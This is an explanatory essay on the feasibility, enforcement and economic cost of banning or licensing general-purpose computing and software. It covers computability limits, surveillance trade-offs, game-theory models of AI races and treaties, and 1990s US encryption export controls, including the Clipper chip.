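# Banning or Licensing General-Purpose Computing: Feasibility, Enforcement and Economic Cost

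## What a general-purpose computer is and what a ban would have to do

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Laptops, phones, servers and games consoles all qualify, and so do the processors inside most modern cars. A ban on general-purpose computing would leave people with machines that run only programs approved by a government or someone acting for it. A software licensing regime is milder, and would forbid anyone to make, sell or run software without an authority's permission. Governments have tried parts of both, from American controls on encryption in the 1990s to the present limits on sales of AI chips, which do the matrix arithmetic that AI requires.

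Critics of banning or licensing general-purpose computers usually argue that enforcement needs surveillance that drives away customers and developers, and that a ban fails whatever its enforcers do at home, because rival countries do not comply. Both claims depend on what an authority would have to inspect, block or confiscate, which in turn depends on how computers work.

Few people have asked for a ban on computers themselves. The calls have come from people worried about something that computers make possible. In 2000 Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay on the dangers of several coming technologies, including AI. He doubted that any shield against them would work, and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", meaning limits on developing whatever is too dangerous. Joy conceded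 that enforcement would require verification (parties to an agreement checking that the others comply) on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, puts regulation among the most promising medium-term answers to AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 are narrower and aim at large concentrations of AI chips. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow opposes restrictions on general-purpose computers. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' congress, he predicted that one industry after another would demand a computer that runs every program except the ones it dislikes.

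### One machine for every program

A computer's program is data, a long list of numbers in memory, whereas a pocket calculator's functions are wired into its circuits. The computer's processor repeatedly fetches the next number, looks up which elementary operation it stands for, and carries out that operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a value, or jumping to another place in the list if a value is zero. No part of the circuit corresponds to a spreadsheet or a chess game, so changing the list makes the same circuit do something else.

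In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, Alan Turing showed that a single device can do whatever any other computing device does, if it can read a description of that device and follow it step by step. Instructions to add one, subtract one and jump on zero are enough for this, given unlimited memory and time. A regulator therefore cannot get rid of a program by getting rid of an instruction. If processors could not multiply, programmers would use repeated addition instead, and their programs would still run, but more slowly.

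Interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, best illustrate the practical difficulty. The interpreter for Python, a popular programming language, carries out the instructions in a text file line by line. Suppose an authority draws up an allowlist, which permits only the programs named on it, and includes the Python interpreter because schools, banks and laboratories depend on it. Each time a user starts the interpreter, the computer checks its code signature, a cryptographic mark that lets a device identify who approved a program. The signature is genuine, so the interpreter starts, and the user opens a text file containing a Python program. The signature check treats this file as a document, which the allowlist does not cover, but the interpreter runs it as a program. By approving the interpreter, the authority has therefore approved every program that anyone will ever write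 in Python.

Removing Python from the approved list would not help much, because many other common programs contain interpreters. Every web browser has one to run the JavaScript in web pages, and most office suites have one for macros. To keep the list strict, an authority would have to either exclude these products in their present form or require approval for every file that an interpreter opens, including a pupil's ten-line exercise. A blocklist, which permits every program not named on it, avoids that burden but covers only the programs that the authority already knows about.

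A general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory, but the time needed may be impractical. A laptop that does a trillion arithmetic operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to do 10^25 operations, and training large AI models has already taken more operations than that. Anyone may have the program for such a calculation and still be unable to run it. Controlling hardware can therefore limit who runs programs that need a great deal of it, even when the software is freely available.

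### The wheel and the car

Doctorow begins by arguing that legislators are not stupid and do not need to be engineers, because rules of thumb usually serve them well. They ask whether a rule will work and what else it will affect. If someone asked Parliament to do something about wheels because bank robbers always escape in cars, it would refuse, since nobody can make a wheel that is useful to everyone except robbers. If someone asked it to ban hands-free phones in cars, people might dispute the evidence, but they would agree that a car without the phone is still a car. A car can lose a feature because it is complex and specialised, whereas a wheel is so simple and general that changing it harms every use.

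Engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except one. A request for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds modest because programs look like features that can be left out, as a car's features can be. Engineers can build what companies sell as an "appliance", which is an ordinary computer with extra software that stops the owner from installing or ending certain programs. Doctorow calls this "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

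One of Doctorow's examples was software that Sony hid on six million music CDs, which detected and blocked attempts to read the sound files and concealed its own presence on the machine. Another was Nintendo's 3DS games console, which checked whether its owner had altered its built-in software and disabled itself if so. Doctorow also described how each control on copying required another. A film company that encrypts a file must then keep the viewer from saving the decrypted version, finding the key, sharing what she has extracted, and telling others how she did it. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 led to laws against most of these acts, but he noted that copying kept getting easier.

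The point about construction seems right. A restricted computer has all the parts of an unrestricted one, plus a mechanism that restricts it, and anyone who removes that mechanism gets the unrestricted machine back. But the word "spyware" conflates software that blocks with software that reports. A signature check compares numbers inside the device and can work without sending information to anyone. Nintendo's console, as Doctorow describes it, disabled itself without reporting its owner. Surveillance comes in later, when the authority wants to know whether people have removed the mechanism or bought machines that never had one. How much surveillance that takes depends on how many people try to evade the restriction and how much evasion the authority will tolerate.

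The wheel comparison is also incomplete, because governments do control some general-purpose goods without redesigning them. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives, so European law limits who may buy it in concentrated form. A rule can restrict the buyer, the seller or the quantity without changing the product. Doctorow is also generalising from music and film when he predicts that bans on programs will be "wholly ineffective". Nearly everyone wanted a copy of those works, and one cracked copy served them all. A program that is useless without scarce hardware, or without regular updates from its maker, is harder to spread in defiance of a ban.

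### What Rice's theorem rules out

A computer able to run anything could test each program beforehand and stop those that would do something forbidden, but the test could not be perfect. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that rules this out. For any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack, no general procedure can correctly determine whether every possible program has it.

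No test can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain forbidden text. If such a test existed, it could be applied to a program with two parts. The first part checks the whole numbers in order for a counterexample to an unsettled conjecture in arithmetic, and finishes only if it finds one. The second part then prints the text. This program prints the text if the conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true, so the test would settle the conjecture. Any program that does not itself print the text could replace the first part, and the test would then determine whether that program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

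The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so a complete check of a finite machine is possible in principle. It is impossible in practice because a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, and therefore two to the power of 137 billion possible states, too many to search.

The cases the theorem does not cover matter more for policy. It applies to a test that must be right about every program, so it does not rule out a test that may answer "not sure" or one that errs on the side of refusal. Linux, the operating system on most servers, checks certain small programs before admitting them to its core and rejects any that fail its safety analysis, including some harmless ones. A test can also answer questions with a time limit. It can find out whether a program prints the text within its first million steps by running it for that many steps. An allowlist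 avoids the problem on the device, because the device checks only whether the program is one that somebody approved, though whoever approved it had to judge its behaviour and may have judged wrongly. Limits on hardware do not depend on how programs behave.

Approximate testing already happens on an enormous scale. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of its app store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, and that its scanner for Android phones now checks over 350 billion apps a day. Most of those must be the same apps, counted again on each phone. These figures cover only what Google caught or checked, so they don't show how much it missed. If the scanner were wrong only once in a million checks, it would still make 350,000 errors a day. A company that wants fewer fraudulent apps can tolerate that, but the theorem is a real obstacle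 for an authority if even one running copy of some program would be a disaster.

### Four levels of control

An authority can try to control the publication of software, its sale, which software devices will run, or how people use it. Each requires a very different kind of monitoring.

To control publication, the authority must review code as it becomes public and decide whether to allow it. Publishing is a public act, so the authority need not enter anyone's home, but the volume of code is a problem. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, is the largest site for storing and sharing code. It counted 630 million projects in its annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), and 395 million of them were public according to *AI takes over GitHub* (2025), FAUN.dev's digest of the report. The site had over 180 million developers in 2025 and over 225 million in 2026, according to *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026)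 from the Japanese technology site @IT. The United States has 38.3 million of them and India 32 million, so even the US government has jurisdiction over about a sixth of them.

Many of these projects are copies, exercises or abandoned experiments, so the number of accepted changes is probably a better guide to the work involved. Programmers on GitHub propose a change through a "pull request", which someone then reviews and merges into the project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports 1.3 billion merged requests for the year to 30 September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. If a licensing office spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 120,000 full-time reviewers for this site alone, compared with fewer than 40,000 two years earlier. A large state could pay for that, though ten minutes is a short time to work out what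 a piece of code does.

AI has contributed a lot to the growth. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on instruction, drafted more than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. Rojas notes that GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it covers only agents the company could detect, and that the share measures pull requests, not lines of code. Unpublished programs may worry a licensing office more than the extra volume. People who can have a program written to order have less need to find a published one, and the office would never see a program that its user doesn't publish.

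Sales are much easier to monitor. Sellers have names, addresses and bank accounts, and they want customers to find them. An authority can require sellers to hold a licence and inspect their records without looking inside any buyer's machine. But a rule about sales would miss the great deal of important software that is free. GitHub's users made 2.5 billion contributions to public projects in the year to September 2026, according to @IT. The rule would cover hardware better, since nobody gives away computers in quantity.

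The authority has to make sure that each machine contains a gate and that the gate stays in place. More than 1.6 billion Windows devices are in use each month, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings*, which covers the company's spring 2026 results. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told investors that autumn that the company had more than 2.5 billion active devices, according to TheWrap's *Apple Services Hit All-Time High of Over $31 Billion*. Google announced 3 billion active Android devices in 2021, as KitGuru reported in *Android surpasses 3 billion active devices milestone*. Together that makes about seven billion machines, nearly one for every person alive, not counting servers, consoles or cars. The total is rough because the companies count devices differently and the Android figure is old.

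Controlling seven billion machines is more feasible than it sounds, because three companies supply most of the operating systems. By ordering Microsoft, Apple and Google to comply, a government could put a gate on most new machines that blocks unapproved software. Phone makers already check software signatures for commercial reasons. Old machines are harder to reach, as are those running Linux, which anyone may copy and alter. To find out whether a gate is still in place, the authority would want remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party cryptographic proof of what software it is running.

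Control over use is the hardest kind of control to enforce, because the same program may be lawful for one person to run and criminal for another. A security engineer and someone breaking into networks can run identical tools. Police can handle this by acting on victims' complaints, which requires no general monitoring. But if the offence is merely running a forbidden program in private, no one complains, and the authority must search people's network traffic, files or screens. Doctorow gives an example of what such access can lead to. The Lower Merion school district, in a suburb of Philadelphia, gave its pupils laptops with software that could operate the camera remotely, so that it could trace missing laptops. Staff used it to photograph pupils thousands of times, at home and at school, awake and asleep.

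## The argument from lost competitiveness and non-complying rivals

Critics claim that surveillance drives away customers and developers, and that rivals do not comply. These two claims break down into six premises, and different evidence would refute each.

1. *Enforcement needs surveillance.* An authority cannot keep forbidden programs off computers without watching what people write, sell or run. A control that held evasion to a tolerable level, without reports from users' machines, would refute this.
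2. *Surveillance damages a software industry.* If sales, releases and employment in a monitored country kept pace with those in similar unmonitored ones, the premise would be false.
3. *Customers and developers can go elsewhere.* It fails if buyers and programmers dislike the monitoring but stay, because nobody else offers what they want.
4. *At least one capable rival will not comply.* The counter-evidence would be a ban on something equally useful that every capable state joined and kept.
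5. *The rival's defection leaves the danger in place.* This is wrong if the harm shrinks as more countries comply, or if it stops at the border.
6. *The rival's defection costs the complying country market share.* Steady exports would refute it, as would buyers who preferred the inspected product.

The premises depend on one another, though critics seldom mention this. If every country monitored its software industry in the same way, customers would have nowhere else to go, so even the loss of customers at home depends on some rival country not adopting the monitoring.

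### How surveillance could hurt a software industry

If a government can order a company to add a backdoor (a hidden or mandated way for a third party to read or control a product) and to keep quiet about it, buyers have little reason to believe the company's denials. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, gives the example of IBM. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM told its clients in an open letter that it would not comply with secret orders of this kind. Peterson and colleagues attribute the letter to fear of losing billions of dollars in profit, and they doubt the promise because the penalties for disobeying or disclosing such an order are severe. Buyers therefore distrust an honest supplier as much as a compromised one. The letter shows only that IBM was worried, but researchers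 and industry groups have since tried to measure actual losses among American firms after Snowden's disclosures and among Australian firms after a 2018 encryption law.

Trade secrets are at risk wherever officials read code before its release. A licensing office would hold the secrets of every firm it licensed, and one theft or corrupt employee could expose them all. Foreign firms would have the most to fear, since the office would belong to a government whose own companies compete with them. But drug companies already give regulators their secrets because they can't enter the market otherwise. Firms will probably accept some risk of exposure if the market is large enough.

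The direct cost of compliance is easier to count. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training an AI model. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, gives the underlying figures as about $25 million for testing and $25 billion for training runs, which comes to only 0.1 per cent. Small cost differences can still matter. Peterson and colleagues hold that a security mechanism costing 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread, but they have in mind firms that are free to choose. A law that adds 3 per cent to every domestic firm's costs puts those firms at a disadvantage only against foreign rivals. Fixed costs are worse for small firms, because a company of five people may have to file the same papers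 as a company of fifty thousand.

*Contra Scott* accepts that the direct cost is small but argues that assessors and approvals slow down all the decisions around them. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, and the essay argues that it strains the business by far more than that. It does not measure the strain, and it grants that the lawyers also prevent harm. The harm from delay is clearer when a company finds a security flaw in its product. The company wants to release a fix the same day, but if each release needed a licence, users would remain exposed until the licensing office had read the code.

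Programmers can emigrate more easily than most workers, and many can work for foreign firms without moving. *Contra Scott* doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would welcome more compliance. One reader replied that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted powerful AI built with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic, an AI company known for its emphasis on safety, but admitted that this was a biased sample. Both views are impressions about rules for a company's products, and programmers may feel differently about a rule that makes their own computers report to the government.

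Reduced experimentation would be the hardest loss to measure, because a program that nobody starts leaves no record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, expects people who believe that everything they do is recorded to become "more guarded and blandly conventional". He is writing about speech and behaviour in general, but programmers under surveillance might well avoid unusual projects too. Licensing would discourage such projects even without surveillance. A bank would hardly notice a $500 fee and a month's wait for its payroll software, but a student with an idea for a weekend project would probably drop it.

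### Remaining danger and lost market share

A country that refuses to join a ban can leave the danger in place without taking sales from countries that comply. If a small country with no software industry allowed a program that helped users start an epidemic, everyone would still be in danger, but no other country would lose customers to it. Conversely, a country that made its phones refuse unapproved apps to stop fraud would protect its own people whatever other countries did, but might lose some export customers to foreign makers of unrestricted phones.

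Whether one country's refusal to comply matters depends on how much damage it could allow. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let a single malicious person cause a pandemic that killed billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for any state to leave its citizens unmonitored, even if its constitution protected privacy. He thinks it is tolerable for a few greenhouse gas polluters to escape regulation, because the harm builds up slowly and governments can penalise them afterwards. Most harm from ordinary software is more like the harm from emissions. A licensing regime that prevented nine-tenths of online fraud would be worth having even if some countries sheltered the rest.

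The market-share argument also has a military version, which holds that the complying country loses power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Enterprise Institute's response to a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

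*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this reasoning into a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ, a positive number that measures rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 100, each has a security of zero. If one pauses while the other advances to 120, the security of the one that paused falls to minus 20. A state that pauses alone therefore always loses security, so both states race. But the formula has no term for the danger that a pause is meant to reduce. The paper assumes that governments value relative capability over absolute safety, and its result depends on that assumption.

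### When a state keeps its word

A treaty can change states' incentives by punishing defection. In an example with invented numbers, states A and B have agreed to ban some kind of program. A state that secretly breaks the agreement gains 10, in sales or military strength, and the other loses 20. Each cell gives A's result first.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
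| **A defects** | 10, −20 | −10, −10 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 10 if it defects, and the same is true of B. Both therefore defect and end at minus 10, although each would have preferred that both comply.

If inspectors catch a defector with probability *p* and the penalty is 40, defecting is worth 10 − 40*p* on average. A defector expects to gain 6 if inspectors catch one in ten, and to lose 10 if they catch half. The expected penalty equals the gain at *p* = 10/40, so a state complies when the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. In general, a state complies when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from defecting.

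Surveillance cannot deter defection if the penalty is too weak. If a state gained 10 by defecting and the penalty were 8, it would still come out 2 ahead even with certain detection. With a penalty of 40, the required chance of detection falls to 25 per cent. The penalty must also be credible, and trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. If the other state punished only half the violations it discovered, the required chance of detection would double to 50 per cent. False accusations raise it too. If inspectors wrongly accused a complying state 10 per cent of the time, compliance would carry an expected loss of 4, and they would have to catch 35 per cent of real defectors.

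How easily inspectors can detect a violation depends mostly on its physical size. Peterson and colleagues note that nuclear weapons work is large enough for satellites to supply useful evidence, whereas a biological laboratory can be small and employ only a few people. Writing a program takes even less space and fewer people. Proposals for AI treaties concentrate on chips and data centres partly for this reason.

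In this game the gain from defecting is 10 whatever the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a case in which the rival's conduct matters. Two players each develop AI either safely or unsafely throughout, and an unsafe player risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. Safety is the better choice against a safe rival once the risk of a setback reaches about 51.5 per cent, but against an unsafe rival only once the risk exceeds about 92.1 per cent. Between those figures each player does best by copying the other, so a state that is willing to comply may defect because it expects its rival to. The setback in this model is an accident, but a penalty that took all of a defector's winnings would work the same way.

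### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals give up when no treaty binds them. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

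If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won anyway one time in *n* and now wins with a more dangerous machine. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that is more than 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk. If the enmity *e* is halved, two teams choose full safety and run no risk.

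The model makes the premise about rivals less absolute, because how far they cut corners depends on how many there are, how much they fear one another's success and how much speed they gain by cutting corners. Governments can influence the first two, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects. But the model assumes a prize for finishing first, which makers of accounting software do not have, and it does not include inspectors or penalties.

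Armstrong's model also complicates verification, because the risk in the two-team example rises from a half to two-thirds when each team knows its own capability, or when every team knows everyone's. In a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, hidden capabilities instead make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. The results may differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas firms that slow down together must keep checking that nobody has sped up. Inspectors could perhaps avoid both problems by confirming that each side keeps to a limit without publishing how capable it is.

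Rivals sometimes hold back without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern in which the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. The trailing firm always races. This pattern is stable at intermediate levels of danger, but so is endless racing by both firms.

Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it has no deterrent effect when only the winner gains much and everyone suffers the disaster alike. A player who stands aside suffers as much if its rival goes ahead, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause, at no risk, or race, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find that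 a state pauses out of self-interest if it thinks the catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. The two papers seem to differ over whether a state's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a mutual pause look limited at present. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition.

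### Bostrom's price for watching everyone

Bostrom describes the most thorough monitoring in this literature. Everyone in his "High-tech Panopticon" wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Such a system could enforce a ban on a program.

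Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total cost would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent only if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries. Bostrom adds that the system would probably save money overall by reducing crime, if it worked as advertised.

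The $140 covers running the system but not its effects on the people wearing the tags. Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are well known, though he lists several, including help for despots and the loss of a refuge for unpopular beliefs. For a software industry the omission is large. The cameras would record every programmer's screen and every company's plans, so the distrust and the exposure of secrets would be as bad as they could be. Bostrom offers the scheme only for technologies that would let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction, and does not claim that it would be desirable overall.

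### Monitoring without a central watcher

Peterson and colleagues look for a form of monitoring that would avoid most of these harms. They prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveal an observation to people only if it meets criteria that everyone has agreed in advance. Anyone could examine the designs, and the monitors would also watch one another, so that no single institution had to be trusted. They reject surveillance from above because it tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch the authorities in return, as the writer David Brin has proposed, could check the abuse but would destroy privacy.

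Peterson and colleagues give one partial precedent. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, started a system called Thinthread that automatically filtered communications and encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled Thinthread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. The episode suggests that the technique is feasible, but also that a government can remove the safeguards at will, which is why Peterson and colleagues do not want any single government to run the network.

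Their case concerns biological weapons and nanotechnology (the precise control of matter at the scale of atoms), and it only partly applies to software. A company might accept a monitor that revealed its secrets only if the company broke a rule. But the monitor would have to recognise forbidden programs, and by Rice's theorem no test can do that without errors. The monitors would also need tamper-proof computers, and Peterson and colleagues estimate that trustworthy processors would perform at least ten times worse than standard ones. Rivals would all have to switch on the monitoring network at the same time, and whichever was ready first might attack instead. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer to this challenge".

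### Large markets and two bans

A government can inspect the products a rival sells in its market even if it cannot inspect the rival's laboratories. The European Union, which has about 450 million inhabitants, required new phones sold there from the end of 2024 to charge through USB-C. Apple changed the iPhone's socket worldwide in 2023. In terms of the two-state game, the penalty is the loss of European sales, and detection is nearly certain because an inspector can buy the phone in a shop. Setting conditions on market access therefore addresses the premise about lost market share quite well for products that rivals want to export. It does little about programs that a rival uses only at home or in its army, and a rival with a very large market of its own loses less by being shut out.

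Bans have also held among rivals. Bostrom, who is generally pessimistic about cooperation between states, counts the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a success. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they developed substitutes. The treaty barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and set up a fund to help them. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

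The United States banned making and selling alcoholic drinks in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. People drank less, especially at first, but criminal suppliers grew rich and corrupted the police. Millions of people wanted alcohol, almost anyone could make it from ordinary groceries, and neighbouring countries continued to produce it legally. Neither buyer nor seller had any reason to complain to the police, so enforcement depended on searches and informers. Peterson and colleagues see the same pattern of marginal success and extensive corruption in decades of efforts against illegal drugs.

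Programs that fit on a laptop resemble alcohol in most of these respects and are even easier to copy. Advanced AI chips are closer to CFCs, since only a few factories can make them. But unlike CFCs, they have no foreseeable substitute and could give a country a lasting military advantage.

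## United States controls on encryption software in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to stop the strongest encryption software from leaving the country, even though software is easy to copy. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress. Soldiers, diplomats and spies were the main users of advanced encryption, so export law put it on the Munitions List with rockets and tanks. It was still on the list when banks, software companies and private citizens began to want it.

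Anyone exporting an item on the list needed the State Department's permission. Americans could make, import and use any encryption at home, so this software licensing regime applied only to exports. It was unclear from the start what counted as an export. If someone in California put a program on the internet and someone in Denmark downloaded it, either, both or neither might have exported it. The Council's committee looked for an official document that answered the question and found none.

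The committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less of what they intercepted. The other was to let the government learn about commercial products and influence their design, because companies had to show officials what they wanted to export.

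### The 40-bit limit

Longer encryption keys take an eavesdropper longer to guess. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so it has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of goods with both civil and military uses. After a single Commerce review, a company could generally sell its product abroad without seeking approval again.

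The committee could find no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, recovered a test order sent to Netscape's online shop with 40-bit encryption. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every possible key in 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's cipher for unclassified data.

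### Applying for a licence

Companies with 40-bit products had the easiest process. The State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company returned the data encrypted with its product. If the encryption was correct and the product used one of two approved ciphers in the prescribed way, it qualified automatically. Products that only handled bank transactions could use encryption of any strength, and the government was also lenient with products that checked a user's identity without hiding any information.

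For anything else, a company could ask the State Department to rule that the product belonged on the Commerce list, or apply for a munitions licence to supply particular foreign customers. The company usually talked to the NSA first about what the product did and what might have to change. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, and a judge could review its decisions. The State Department had no deadline and could keep its reasons secret, and its decisions could not be appealed.

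Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications and took a few weeks at most. Companies replied that they did not apply when preliminary talks had gone badly, and that the official processing time left out months of earlier negotiation. Both accounts can be true, because the approval rate included products that companies had weakened to pass but not those they had abandoned. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised rapid approval, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

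Large companies had lawyers to handle the licensing rules, but small ones were the most likely to leave encryption out. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks that the rules would probably have allowed. This is some evidence that licensing discourages experiments, but it comes from testimony, and nobody counted the products that were never released. Several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that criticism would hurt their next license application.

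The export limit also weakened encryption in the United States, where the law allowed any strength. About half of the American industry's sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a program cost more than supporting one. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but the version it offered on the internet had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the downloadable version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy, knowing that most companies did not want to make two versions.

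### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, provided that the police could read the encrypted communications. The offer relied on key escrow, which means storing copies of encryption keys so that authorities can obtain them, and the first device to use it was the Clipper chip. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at the telephone company AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T had announced a device in 1992 that encrypted telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to put the Clipper chip in the device instead and promised to buy a large number at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

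Each chip had a serial number and a unique permanent key. Two government agencies each held a share of the permanent key, and both shares were needed to use it. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a new key for that call. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a short packet containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with authority to tap the line recorded the packet and the call, read the serial number, and asked the two agencies for their shares. They could then combine the shares to decrypt the call's key and listen to the conversation. To make users send the packet, the designers built the chip to decrypt nothing until it received a packet that looked valid.

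In 1994 Blaze tested a related device that the NSA had given him and found that this last check was weak. A user could exchange encrypted messages with other escrow devices and leave the police unable to read them. The flaw did not help outsiders to eavesdrop, but The New York Times (1994) reported that it could make Clipper no more useful to the government than the encryption already on sale. NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the technique was too slow for telephone calls, and that people avoiding the police would more probably buy a device without escrow. This was a fair defence of the engineering, but it conceded the critics' main point that the criminals whom the government hoped to catch had no need to buy a Clipper chip.

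Few people wanted a Clipper device, and AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product. Blaze thinks that key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software could already encrypt at almost no cost per copy, while Clipper required expensive hardware. A database of everyone's keys would also have attracted thieves, and the NSA had designed the cipher in secret, so outsiders could not examine it. The government tried again later in the decade with what it called "key recovery" schemes, in which businesses or third parties could hold the keys.

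The escrow schemes hurt the reputation of American products that had no escrow. A subcommittee advising the president on exports reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a backdoor. American policy made the claim believable, though some may have made it to help their own industries.

### Counting foreign products

If foreign companies sold equally good encryption, the controls would cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a survey of encryption products in 1993 and had found 656 foreign ones by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) updated the survey using appeals to specialist mailing lists, trade magazines, buyers' guides and web searches. The update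 found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 used ciphers that support longer keys than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

A product in the survey was not necessarily good or popular. The committee had looked at the earlier survey, whose compilers had brochures for more than 800 American and foreign products but had copies of fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. Even the brochures showed serious faults. One British program accepted a key one character long, and an Israeli program let the user set the minimum length to zero. The committee saw no reason to think American security products were better on average than foreign ones, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged them comparable.

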